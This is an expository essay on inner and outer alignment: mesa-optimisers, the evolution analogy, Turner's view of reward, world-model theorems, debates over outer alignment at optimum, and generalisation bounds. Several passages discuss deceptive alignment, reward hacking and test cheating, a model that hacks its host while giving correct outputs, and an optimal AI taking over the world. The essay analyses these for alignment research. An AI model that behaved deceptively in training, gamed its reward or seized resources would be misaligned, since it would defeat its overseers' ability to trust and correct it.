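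Gradient descent also has to be able to reach the planner. It improves a model in small steps, so there must be a path to the planner along which performance mostly rises, but part of a search algorithm may be useless. Such a path is more likely in larger networks, which can represent more algorithms, and in models that can store intermediate results. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day. Language models that write out long working before they answer can now store many intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a task which involves predicting people may favour a mesa-optimiser, because people plan, and a model could reuse its machinery for reasoning about their plans to make plans of its own.

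None of these conditions depends on how low the loss is. A bad planner can have a high loss and a complete lookup table has zero loss, so knowing that a model has reached the minimum isn't enough to tell which of the two it is.

### The case of human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), on the website of the research institute MIRI, lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. In item 16, he writes that training a model very hard on an exact loss function does not by itself create a representation of the loss inside the model that the model continues to pursue when circumstances change.

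His example is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors over a very long time for one quantity, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on. It produced people who want food, sex, friends and children, and who mostly don't care how common their genes are. In the ancestral environment those wants led to a fair number of descendants. Then technology changed the environment, and many people now use contraception.

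Yudkowsky also argues that once a system starts to generalise widely, its capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. His reason is that a creature with false beliefs about the world makes wrong predictions that harm it, so selection keeps correcting the beliefs. No similar process corrects a goal that agrees with the training objective on the cases tested so far but disagrees elsewhere.

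One example is enough to refute a general law that selecting for some quantity always produces a creature that pursues it. It can't show how often the law fails, let alone that it will fail for a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the same comparison, call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that such a failure can happen, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

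A common objection is that evolution could change only DNA, which shapes a brain indirectly, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and might therefore install a goal more exactly. Yudkowsky anticipates this and replies that people who make the objection give great weight to cases in which no general intelligence emerged and little to the only case in which one did. That is a fair complaint about how they weigh evidence, but it does not address the proposed mechanism. A better reply is that gradient descent, however directly it adjusts the weights, does so according to the loss, which is the same for every goal that produces the same training behaviour.

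Another objection is that our ancestors could not have pursued genetic fitness because they had no concept of a gene, whereas a modern language model has been trained on text about loss functions and rewards before fine-tuning begins. This difference is real, and it means a model could pursue its training objective, but it doesn't show that training would favour that outcome over the alternatives.

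Evolution also differs from the case at issue here because it is a search that stopped far from its optimum. No ancestral human came near the highest possible fitness. Yudkowsky himself attributes the problem to the first passable solutions that a limited search finds. Someone could accept everything he says about humans and still hold that a search that reached the minimum would end differently. The stone game suggests otherwise, since all three programs are at the minimum and only one represents the objective. But then the argument depends on the stone game, and evolution adds little to it.

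### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, reaches a similar premise from the mechanics of reinforcement learning. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly after each attempt. In the simplest of them, an action $a$ taken in situation $s$ and followed by reward $R$ changes the weights like this:

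$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, R\, \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a|s)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely in that situation, and the reward is only a multiplier that sets how far the weights move. The network need not receive the reward as an input, predict it or represent it. Turner says that reward "chisels" computation into the network, and suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of "reward".

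Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At first, the robot's decisions depend on things like where the rubbish is and how to grip it, so the updates strengthen its tendency to act on those things. Later, the robot works out what the button does and could press it itself. Turner expects it to decline, because by then it cares about putting rubbish away and can foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it is.

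Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The definition does not require a search or an explicit representation of reward, so a reward optimiser need not be a mesa-optimiser. The robot in his story is not a reward optimiser, although its training record may be perfect.

Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, as the colour red did in the maze, and he too cites evolution.

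Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge to a policy with the highest possible reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent explores everything. If taking a drug on the other side of the world yielded an enormous reward, such an algorithm would eventually send the agent there. A real agent will never try most of the actions open to it, and an action it never tries produces no update. A robot with a perfect record of putting rubbish away may never have touched the button, and its record would then contain no evidence about what it would do with the button.

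The story assumes a good deal about the robot, which must already have fairly stable values about rubbish before it understands the button and must be able to foresee its own retraining. Turner accepts part of this, since he advises keeping the button out of reach of a robot that might hit it by accident early in training. He also grants that an agent that uses much of its computation to search directly for high reward might well be a reward optimiser.

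In a later essay, Turner withdraws one of his arguments. He had argued that an agent has no concept of reward early in reinforcement learning, so there is no reasoning about reward for the updates to strengthen. But language models learn about reward from their pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it.

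In that essay, Turner also argues that the many reports of models cheating on tests don't prove that models seek reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code, without solving the problem, has found an unintended way to get a good score, whether or not it cares about the score. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model by stages towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model almost never did in about 33,000 trials. He concedes that researchers have no reliable test for why a model acts as it does. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward" in its reasoning may be using the phrase loosely, or copying the way people write about AI.

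### Where Yudkowsky and Turner disagree

So both men deny that optimising for something produces a system that pursues it, and both cite evolution. Yet Turner quotes item 16 among the passages of *AGI Ruin* he disagrees with, in a piece that began as an appendix to his essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*.

Yudkowsky and Turner disagree about the usual scheme, in which developers first write down an objective that is safe to maximise, then get the model to adopt exactly that objective. Yudkowsky takes item 16 to mean that the second step fails, so the model ends up with a goal that nobody chose, which is lethal in a powerful system. Turner thinks the scheme itself is a mistake. If a trained model won't maximise the reward, the reward doesn't need to be safe to maximise. He thinks developers should instead ask which rewards, given when,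 will build the habits and values they want. Strictly speaking, the rubbish robot fails to pursue its training objective, but this is good because it does what its owner wanted.

Turner's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those might involve the rubbish or something that merely goes along with it. Turner imagines a robot that always works in a blue room, and asks why anyone would expect it to learn a goal about reward any more than a goal about blue walls. But the training record alone also gives no more support to a goal about rubbish than to one about blue walls. To favour the rubbish goal, Turner has to rely on a view about which computations are already present and easy to strengthen.

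The crux seems to be whether developers can control what a model values. Yudkowsky holds that when training can score only outputs, there is no general method for putting a particular property inside a model or checking that it is there. Turner is more hopeful that developers can learn to shape a model's values. Evolution doesn't help much to decide between them, because nobody chose the ancestral environment with a result in mind, examined the intermediate stages, or started again when the result looked wrong.

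### What good performance does reveal

The argument so far has been that we can infer little about what is inside a model from its performance. But some recent theorems show that a model that performs well on enough different goals contains accurate information about its environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that receives a goal as an instruction and then acts. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest one. The agent's failure rate is $\delta$ if its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. This is what they mean by bounded regret. They prove that anyone who can query the agent can estimate the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state,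 with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one reveals $p$ to within 0.1 at depth 501.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.35, and someone who doesn't know this figure wants to find it out. The agent gets a choice. It can press a green button, and then at most $k$ of its next 20 pulls of the lever must open the hatch. Or it can press a red button, and then more than $k$ of them must. An agent that is good at achieving goals presses the button for the more likely outcome:

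| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | red |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | red |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | green |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | green |

The choice changes between 6 and 7, so the probability is roughly between 6/20 and 7/20. More pulls give a more precise estimate, and the same procedure works for every other action and state. Without any information about the lever, an agent could choose well only by being lucky every time.

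The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and doesn't act at random. The theorem is stated for an agent that meets the bound on every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof uses only $n$ of those goals.

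Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions. For agents that act partly at random, a similar result holds if the failure rate is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose between the buttons by coin toss every time and reveal nothing. The result also covers agents that can't see the full state, even those that see nothing at all. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the hidden states, so a blind agent has to know the odds to choose its first press. After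 that it can move at random until it succeeds, even though it won't notice when it does. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the hidden world. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) recovers a model of the observations, provided that the environment can be reset and the agent queried repeatedly from the same point.

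The variety and length of an agent's goals matter a great deal here. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of an agent concerned only with the next state need not reveal a useful bound on even one probability. Its choices can show which of two levers is more likely to open the hatch, but not how likely either is.

An agent trained on just one reward function reveals something about its environment, though far from everything. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that someone who starts out knowing nothing about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions gains exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits about it by learning the best policy for a single reward. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities.

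Writing the policy down as a table, with one of five actions for each of 20 states, also takes 46 bits. A lookup table therefore contains as much of this information as a planner with the same behaviour. Harwood and colleagues say that their result is about how much information a policy contains, not the form it takes inside the agent.

### Why a world model is not a goal

The theorem of Richens and colleagues has the same limitation. They define a world model as something that can be reconstructed from the agent's choices, and they state that they have not shown the agent using it to plan. An enormous table with an entry for every goal, state and stage of progress would also satisfy the theorem. Training would not realistically produce such a table, and an agent that handles thousands of long goals with a limited number of weights more plausibly stores the facts once and works out its moves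 from them. This is the compression argument again, and it makes a planner likely but does not prove that there is one.

A planner with a perfect world model could be pursuing any goal. Richens and colleagues describe an agent's goal, world model and policy as three quantities, any two of which help to determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their own theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal, so it takes the goal as given. The person querying the agent supplies the goal, and the agent is by definition competent at whatever it is asked to do. The theorem does not cover what the agent would seek if nobody gave it a goal, or whether it has a standing aim that could conflict with an instruction.

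Zero training loss also does not satisfy the theorem's premise, because the bound on the agent's failures has to hold for all the goals used in the proof, including any it was not trained on. If a model does meet that condition, the theorem confirms half of Yudkowsky's argument about beliefs and goals, namely that wide competence requires accurate information about the world, because errors in that information would make the agent fail at some goals. A planner needs the same information whether it is trying to win the stone game or to take the last stone.

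## The argument that a right objective, fully optimised, gives an aligned model

A perfect score does not show what goal a model has, as the stone game showed. One way around this is to reason about the objective instead of the model. If every model with the best possible score would be safe, we don't need to know which one training produced. In 2020 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, turned this idea into a short proof. The dispute that followed was mostly about which inputs count towards "the best possible score".

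### Outer alignment at optimum

Evan Hubinger, the first-named author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, calls a loss function outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs optimally on it is at least trying to do what we want. If $L(M)$ is the loss of model $M$, the condition is that for every $M$,

$$L(M) = \min_{M'} L(M') \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ is trying to do what we want}$$

The minimum is taken over all functions from inputs to outputs, including those that no real network could represent. A single bad model at the minimum disqualifies the loss function, even if training would never find that model.

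Hubinger chose the word "trying" to allow for honest mistakes. If the objective is to imitate a well-meaning person exactly, a perfect imitator will repeat that person's mistakes, and Hubinger still wants to call the imitator aligned.

He accepts that real training won't reach the minimum loss, but he cares about it because of Goodhart's law. If developers know that the models with the lowest possible loss are aligned, they at least know that the loss isn't misleading at its minimum, though it could still be misleading at higher values.

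This definition doesn't specify which data the loss is averaged over, but Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) does. It defines an objective as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. An agent is intent aligned if it would do nothing that people judge bad or dangerous when pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes. A footnote defines "perfect training and infinite data" as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters, including inputs in deployment.

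In the red-door maze, whether the reward for reaching the door passes the test depends on the footnote. If only the training mazes count, the red-seeking agent is optimal, so the reward fails. If mazes with blue doors that the model encounters later also count, only agents that reach the door are optimal, so the reward passes.

### Wentworth's two cases

In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), which came shortly before that footnote, Wentworth took the average over the training distribution $P$. For reinforcement learning, with $r_t$ as the reward at step $t$, an optimal policy is then

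$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose training produces a policy that behaves in ways people don't want.
2. Either this policy earns the highest possible expected reward on the training distribution, or it doesn't.
3. If it does, a policy can be optimal for the objective and still be unaligned, so the objective was wrong.
4. If it doesn't, another policy would have scored higher and training missed it, so optimisation was incomplete.
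5. Therefore, if the objective is right and optimisation is complete, the policy is aligned.

These steps don't depend on what is inside the model, so they apply to a lookup table as much as to a planner. They also apply to deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case of a model that works out that it is in training, behaves as training rewards until it is deployed, and then pursues a goal of its own. If such a model gets the top score in training, Wentworth blames the objective for giving that score to a model nobody would want.

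He illustrates the two cases with human evolution. He treats the modern use of contraceptive pills as a failure of the objective, because our ancestors had no such pills and fitness in their environment was a poor stand-in for fitness today. He attributes masturbation to incomplete optimisation. It was always available and presumably lowered fitness a little (one commenter doubts that it did), so a more thorough search would probably have got rid of it.

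Wentworth reserves the term "inner alignment" for failures of the second type. Hubinger and colleagues had introduced it for the question of whether a mesa-optimiser's own objective matches the training objective. On Wentworth's account, a mesa-optimiser causes a separate problem only if it exploits a weakness in the training algorithm. Some genes exploit natural selection in a similar way. A sexually reproducing organism normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring, but certain variants get passed to more than half, and they can persist even if they make the organism somewhat less fertile. On this account, inner alignment is easy in principle, because one only has to optimise fully. In practice, full optimisation is often unachievable, as discussed in the earlier section on reaching the minimum.

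### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo objected in the comments on Wentworth's essay that this definition makes almost every failure a failure of the objective. Training environments never match the real world exactly, and developers can't simulate every dangerous opportunity a model might have. If a model misbehaves in a situation that training left out, Wentworth has to call the objective wrong. Wentworth replied that the training environment needn't be identical to the real world, but the training procedure has to handle the shifts people care about. He mentioned methods that learn causal structure as one way to do this.

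Ngo preferred to classify bad behaviour differently. He called it an outer alignment problem if the training reward, or a natural extension of it, would have scored the behaviour highly, and an inner alignment problem if the model was a mesa-optimiser that deliberately chose the behaviour to further its goals. He called anything else an ordinary robustness problem.

Wentworth tried to restate his argument in Ngo's terms. He argued that if the reward function scores the bad behaviour highly, the objective is wrong, and if it doesn't, training failed to optimise the objective.

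That argument doesn't work for the maze. When the red-seeking agent walks past a blue door to a red object, the reward function gives it 0, so the objective is not at fault in Ngo's sense. Training also fully optimised the objective, since the agent earned the highest possible reward in every training maze. Wentworth's two cases cover every possibility only if the choice of training mazes counts as part of the objective. Ngo suspected that this was the root of the disagreement, and Wentworth agreed that one could treat the objective and the choice of data separately.

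### Rare mistakes and unlimited data

Wentworth also disagreed with Hubinger about deception. Hubinger holds that deception is never a failure of the objective. He argues that a deceptive model has to do something wrong at some point, which raises its loss on that input. With unlimited data, that input counts towards the total loss, so the model isn't optimal.

Wentworth answered that unlimited training data can still come from the wrong distribution. An input on which the model misbehaves may be rare in training but common in use. Suppose the model's loss is 1 on that input and 0 on all others. If the input makes up one in ten million training inputs, the average loss over the training distribution is 0.0000001. If it makes up one in a hundred inputs in use, the average loss in use is 0.01, which is 100,000 times as high. A training set of a million examples would omit the input about 90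 per cent of the time, and the training loss would then be exactly zero.

Hubinger replied that he meant all the data, from both training and use. He thinks the frequencies don't matter in supervised learning, where each input comes with a right answer, because a perfect loss requires the model to be right on every data point, and even a population loss of 0.0000001 isn't perfect.

Wentworth objected that this holds only if identical inputs always have the same label. He gave the example of a model that predicts from an MRI scan whether the patient has cancer. A scan doesn't contain enough information to determine this, so with unlimited data the same image would appear with both labels. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data, but only 30 per cent do in the hospital that uses the model. A model that must answer yes or no does best in training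 by answering "yes", which is wrong 40 per cent of the time. In the hospital, "yes" is wrong 70 per cent of the time, while "no" would be wrong only 30 per cent. More training data from the same source would not change the model's answer.

To see how far each of them is right, we can write the population loss as a sum over inputs:

$$L_{\text{pop}}(f) = \sum_x P(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,\big|\,x\big]$$

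If $f$ can be any function, we can pick the best output for each $x$ separately. This choice doesn't depend on $P(x)$, the frequency of the input, as long as the input occurs, which supports Hubinger, but it depends on how often each label goes with $x$, which supports Wentworth. So a perfect model stays perfect under a covariate shift if the training distribution includes every input that occurs in use, but it may not under a concept shift.

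Deception normally involves an input that has a clearly acceptable answer, which the model doesn't give. So Hubinger is right about deception at the exact optimum. But training can't set a real network's output separately for every input. As Wentworth points out, any learner treats many different images alike, and the best single answer for a group of images depends on how common each one is. In practice, a developer also couldn't distinguish a population loss of 0.0000001 from zero.

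In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions determine which situations it gets into, so it can earn the maximum reward even if it would behave terribly in situations it never reaches. Hubinger therefore asks for the best policy in the environment the model actually experiences over its lifetime. He admits this is hard to specify, since a reward designed for a training environment may not be defined for the whole world.

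### The repaired implication

After these exchanges Wentworth added an update to his essay. He had come to think that Hubinger and Ngo were using "outer alignment" in a way that leaves out generalisation error altogether. He called this a reasonable way to divide things up, although he found the names misleading. On their definitions his argument becomes:

$$\text{right objective} + \text{no generalisation error} + \text{full optimisation} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{aligned model}$$

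Full optimisation means the model gets the best possible score in training. If there is no generalisation error, it also gets the best possible score on the inputs it receives in use. If the objective is right, every model with the best possible score on those inputs is aligned, so this one is too. The argument is valid, and the difficulty lies in showing that its premises are true.

One of the commenters on the essay used the red-door maze to tell the premises apart. He compared a reward for reaching the exit with a reward for reaching anything red. With some other agents added, and assuming that all anyone wants is for the agent to reach the door, the cases are:

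| Reward | What the agent does | Right objective? | No generalisation error? | Full optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For doors | Goes to doors | yes | yes | yes |
| For doors | Goes to red things | yes | **no** | yes |
| For doors | Replays memorised routes | yes | **no** | yes |
| For red things | Goes to red things | **no** | yes | yes |
| For doors | Gets lost half the time everywhere | yes | yes | **no** |

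The commenter argued that the fix depends on which premise fails. With a reward for red things, training generally can't end in an aligned model, so the fourth row needs a new reward. With a reward for doors, an aligned model is among the optimal ones, but the training mazes may lead to a different one, so the second row needs better data. He also saw a weakness in this scheme, because switching to another acceptable objective may sometimes be easier than finding the right data for the current one. Developers would then fix a generalisation problem by changing the objective.

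The table gives the same diagnosis for the red-seeking agent and the agent that replays its routes. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* distinguishes them by splitting the generalisation premise into objective robustness, which is roughly the absence of goal misgeneralisation, and capability robustness, which is the absence of capability misgeneralisation. The red-seeking agent lacks objective robustness, and the route-replaying agent lacks capability robustness. An outer-aligned objective and objective robustness together give intent alignment. Adding capability robustness gives what Hubinger calls impact alignment, which means that the agent actually avoids harmful actions.

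Wentworth also concluded that mesa-optimisers are a problem in their own right only when they exploit flaws in the training algorithm, because generalisation can fail whether or not a model contains one. This correctly identifies which premise fails, but it leaves out the greater harm that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do. According to Ngo, people coined the term "inner alignment" to single out this especially worrying type of generalisation failure.

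A model could also be aligned even though one of the premises is false, like the rubbish robot in Turner's story. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner adds that human values are a mismatch of this kind, because people don't simply pursue whatever the brain's reward circuitry rewards.

### Memorised data and side effects

In a footnote, Hubinger requires optimal loss on every input that a model ever encounters. Ngo pointed out that these inputs are finite in number, so a model could satisfy the condition by memorising them. He suggested requiring optimal loss on every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger declined because that condition is stronger than he needs and harder to define.

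The definition covers every function with optimal loss, including the memorising model, even though nobody could build that model on purpose because it would need the answers to questions people haven't yet asked. A list of stored answers isn't trying to do anything. If that disqualifies it, no loss function can be outer aligned at optimum, because some lookup table always reaches the minimum loss on a finite list of inputs. One could instead accept any model whose outputs are harmless on the listed inputs, whether or not it is trying to do anything. A loss function could then be outer aligned at optimum, but this property would no longer depend on what the model would do with an input outside the list.

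A second objection concerns effects that the loss doesn't measure. Take a model $M$ with optimal loss, and let $M'$ be a program that gives the same output for every input but also hacks the computer it runs on. A loss that depends only on outputs is the same for both, so $M'$ is also optimal. By this reasoning, no such loss function is outer aligned at optimum, unless no model is optimal for it. A commenter on Wentworth's essay applies the same idea to deception. A model might give the correct answer to every possible input and still pursue its own goal, because computing an answer itself affects the outside world.

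Hubinger's response is to count all such effects as part of the model's output. $M$ and $M'$ are then different functions, but $M'$ is still at the minimum if the loss depends only on the text or label that the model returns. For the response to succeed, the loss would have to penalise everything harmful that the computation might do, and ordinary training losses don't.

Both objections depend on the definition covering every function with optimal loss, however strange. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* discusses a version that drops this requirement. In that version, a reward is outer aligned if outcomes would be good enough when the actual AI system maximised it to the best of its abilities. Developers could then ignore a loophole that only a far more capable system could exploit. But the answer holds only for a particular system and use, so they have to reassess the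 reward for each more capable successor.

### Which data define optimal prediction

Prediction looks like the easiest objective to defend, since a perfect predictor gives right answers. In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Lukas Finnveden defends it against a worry about universal priors. A universal prior gives every computer program a starting weight, which is smaller for longer programs. To predict the next observation, one discards the programs that have already been wrong and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. The worry is that some fairly short programs may describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might make their program predict our data correctly for a long time, then give a false prediction when that would bring them power over our world. Hubinger had treated this as a reason to think that optimal prediction is not outer aligned.

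Finnveden points out that an AI that imitates people also works by prediction, because it predicts what a person would do and then does it. Anyone who rejects prediction on these grounds must also reject imitation, which Hubinger had favoured. More importantly, a malign program can gain power only by making a false prediction, which increases its loss, so it isn't optimal by the standard in Hubinger's footnote. Finnveden thinks a model that answers every science question correctly has no way to work against anyone. There is still a danger that a model will predict well in training and badly later, but that is a failure of generalisation.

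Correct answers can do harm too. A reply to *Formal inner alignment prospectus* imagines people asking a model what a manipulative character called Dr Nefarious will do. If the model answers correctly, he can influence them by choosing his behaviour to shape the answer they get. If it answers incorrectly, it has failed as a predictor.

Finnveden himself makes an exception for predictions that affect what they predict. A model might, for example, publish the probability that a bank will fail. Depositors stay calm if it announces 20 per cent but panic if it announces 99 per cent, and in either case the bank then fails with the announced probability. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected logarithmic loss is about 0.50 for the 20 per cent forecast and 0.06 for the 99 per cent forecast. If optimal performance means the lowest total loss, the optimal model announces 99 per cent and causes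 the panic.

He doubts that ordinary supervised learning would teach a model to manipulate its future questions in this way, because each update penalises a wrong answer immediately, even if that answer would lead to easier questions later. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, tentatively agreed for plain gradient descent, but expected the opposite in some other setups, such as when an outer process repeatedly adjusts the training settings according to how well the model does.

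A harder problem for Finnveden is to say what "optimal" means on inputs for which nobody has recorded an answer. He distinguishes four cases according to where the right answer comes from:

| Source of the right answer | Example | What optimal performance could mean |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks it | Chess | Winning, as the program defines it |
| The world provides it | Predicting what a camera will record | Matching what the camera then records |
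| A person supplies it | Labelling photographs | Giving the label that the person would have given |
| Nobody supplies it separately | A language model trained on internet text | Unclear for prompts that nobody has written |

For the language model, one has to imagine a source that produces far more text than exists. Finnveden considers using a universal prior as that source, but this brings back the malign programs and makes almost nothing outer aligned. Another option is to ask how people would continue the text if they became very good at predicting it, though this may not work for a model far more capable than people. The option he likes best, which he admits is contrived, uses quantum randomness. He would take all the ways history could have gone since some past date, keep those in which researchers in 2020 trained the same model on the same text, and score the model on the other text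 in those histories.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the definition assumes our world isn't a simulation, which no model could verify. He also thought that Finnveden had changed the definition rather than discovered something about prediction. Finnveden answered that he was only applying Hubinger's existing footnote, which already requires unrealistically perfect knowledge. Kokotajlo accepted that the dispute was mostly about words.

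Shah agreed that malign priors are not a fault in the objective, for a simpler reason. Predicting with a universal prior is a way of learning from limited data, whereas outer alignment at optimum concerns what happens after learning is complete. But he didn't much like this concept of outer alignment. If the objective were to do the best possible science, he said, the literal optimum would be an AI that takes over the world to get more computers and laboratories. Finnveden thought this depends on the setup, and that the optimum is harmless for, say, an image classifier. Shah asked whether the classifier's loss would still be outer aligned if someone swapped the labels for cats and dogs, or labelled people as gorillas. If so, the concept seemed empty to him, and if not, he argued, the original loss isn't outer aligned either, because someone could always improve its categories. Finnveden was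 inclined to call the classifier with bad labels aligned but less useful.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that prediction isn't a well-defined target until someone specifies a prior or a distribution. He accepts that prediction is more or less outer aligned if the target is the loss on the inputs the model will actually receive. But the remaining problem is then itself a prediction problem. Developers could penalise a model during training for each later betrayal if they could foresee it. They can't, so the claim that prediction is outer aligned is technically true but doesn't bring them any closer to a safe model. This objection is hard to disagree with, and it applies to any objective that counts as right only because its definition includes all future inputs.

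### Behaviour in training and behaviour in use

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Shah proposed a way to separate outer from inner alignment without referring to the literal optimum. Outer alignment would mean that the reward function encourages good behaviour on the training distribution. Inner alignment, or robustness, would mean that the trained model behaves well on the deployment distribution. In a variant, the model only has to avoid catastrophes in deployment. Meeting the training condition would show developers that the model is useful, and meeting the deployment condition would show them that it is safe.

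Shah prefers this definition because people can check behaviour on the training distribution, whereas Hubinger's definition requires them to reason about every situation that could come up. Shah adds that, under his own definitions, only inner alignment ultimately matters, and a right objective is just a means to it.

The three ways of dividing up failures disagree even about the maze. In both of the cases below, every training door is red and the agent goes to a red object when it meets a blue door:

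| Division | Reward for doors | Reward for red things |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's original: objective together with training data | wrong objective | wrong objective |
| Hubinger's: objective on all inputs the model meets | generalisation failure | wrong objective |
| Shah's: behaviour in training, then in use | generalisation failure | generalisation failure |

Shah's classification can change with the training data. If developers add mazes with blue doors and red objects, the reward for red things encourages bad behaviour during training, so it becomes a wrong objective by his definition too.

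There were several definitions, and researchers applied them inconsistently. *Pop quiz* describes a quiz that Shah later gave to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called one scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called another inner misalignment, although the second scenario was the first with more information. Shah concluded that sorting failures into "outer" and "inner" is a mistake.

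Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, criticises the definition of robustness in a review of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. Hubinger calls an agent robust if it performs well even on inputs unlike its training data, but Kosoy says it is unclear what "well" means or what the agent may assume. She guesses that he means an agent that keeps learning while in use, or one that notices unfamiliar inputs and fails gracefully. She also doubts that intent alignment and capability robustness are enough to prevent harm. Her example is a well-meaning AI researcher who builds a dangerous AI without realising it, where it isn't obvious in what sense the researcher's capabilities have failed. She thinks the definitions need mathematics, at least for a very simple toy model.

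Her complaint about robustness rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which roughly state that no learner does better than another on unseen inputs, averaged over every possible way of scoring them. For example, suppose that the training mazes all have red doors, and that two rules for scoring a new maze with a blue door and a red object are equally likely. One gives 1 for reaching the door and 0 for reaching the red object, and the other does the reverse. The door-seeking agent and the red-seeking agent then both score one half on average. Expecting either to do better requires an assumption about how the new mazes relate to the old ones.

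## What a perfect training record guarantees about new inputs

A perfect training record guarantees nothing about new inputs without an assumption about how they relate to the training inputs. Stronger assumptions give stronger guarantees, usually as an upper bound on the model's error.

### With no assumption

Suppose every input is a string of 10 bits, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and the right answer to each is yes or no. A model has trained on 1,000 of them and gets them all right. A function with that record can still give either answer on each of the other 24, so $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, different functions have the same perfect record. They range from one that gets all 24 remaining inputs right to one that gets them all wrong. On average they get 12 right, the same as guessing, and only about 1.1 per cent get 18 or more.

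If all 1,024 inputs come up equally often in use, the average function is wrong only 1.2 per cent of the time, even though it gets half of the 24 new inputs wrong. This low error rate depends on that assumption and on the small number of possible inputs. With 100-bit inputs, about 13 characters of plain text, there are more than $10^{30}$ possibilities, and a trillion training examples would cover less than one part in $10^{18}$ of them.

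The count also treats all the fitting functions as equally likely. A real training method has an inductive bias that favours some of them, as the next section explains.

### Fresh inputs from the same source

Now assume that the $m$ training examples are independent draws from the training distribution, that new inputs come from the same distribution, and that training can return only functions from a finite set $H$, which the developers fixed before they saw the data. Take one function in $H$ with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$. It gets a random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $m$ examples right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such functions, so the probability that any of them has a perfect record is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$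 and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in $H$ with a perfect record satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Suppose 1,000,000 bits are enough to specify any function in $H$. Then $\ln|H|$ is at most 693,147. With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the true error is at most about 0.7 per cent. Nearly all of this bound comes from the size of $H$. Raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9999 per cent adds only about 9 to the numerator.

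Large networks have too many weights for the formula to be much use. If a network has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, $\ln|H|$ is about 89 billion, and a guarantee of at most 1 per cent error would take about 9 trillion independent examples. A better way of counting functions wouldn't help much, because a bound that depends only on $H$ and $m$ is the same for random and true labels. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues fitted both perfectly, but its test error was 90 per cent with random labels and 14 per cent with true labels. Any such bound must therefore be at least 90 per cent in both cases. A useful bound has to take account of which function the training method picks.

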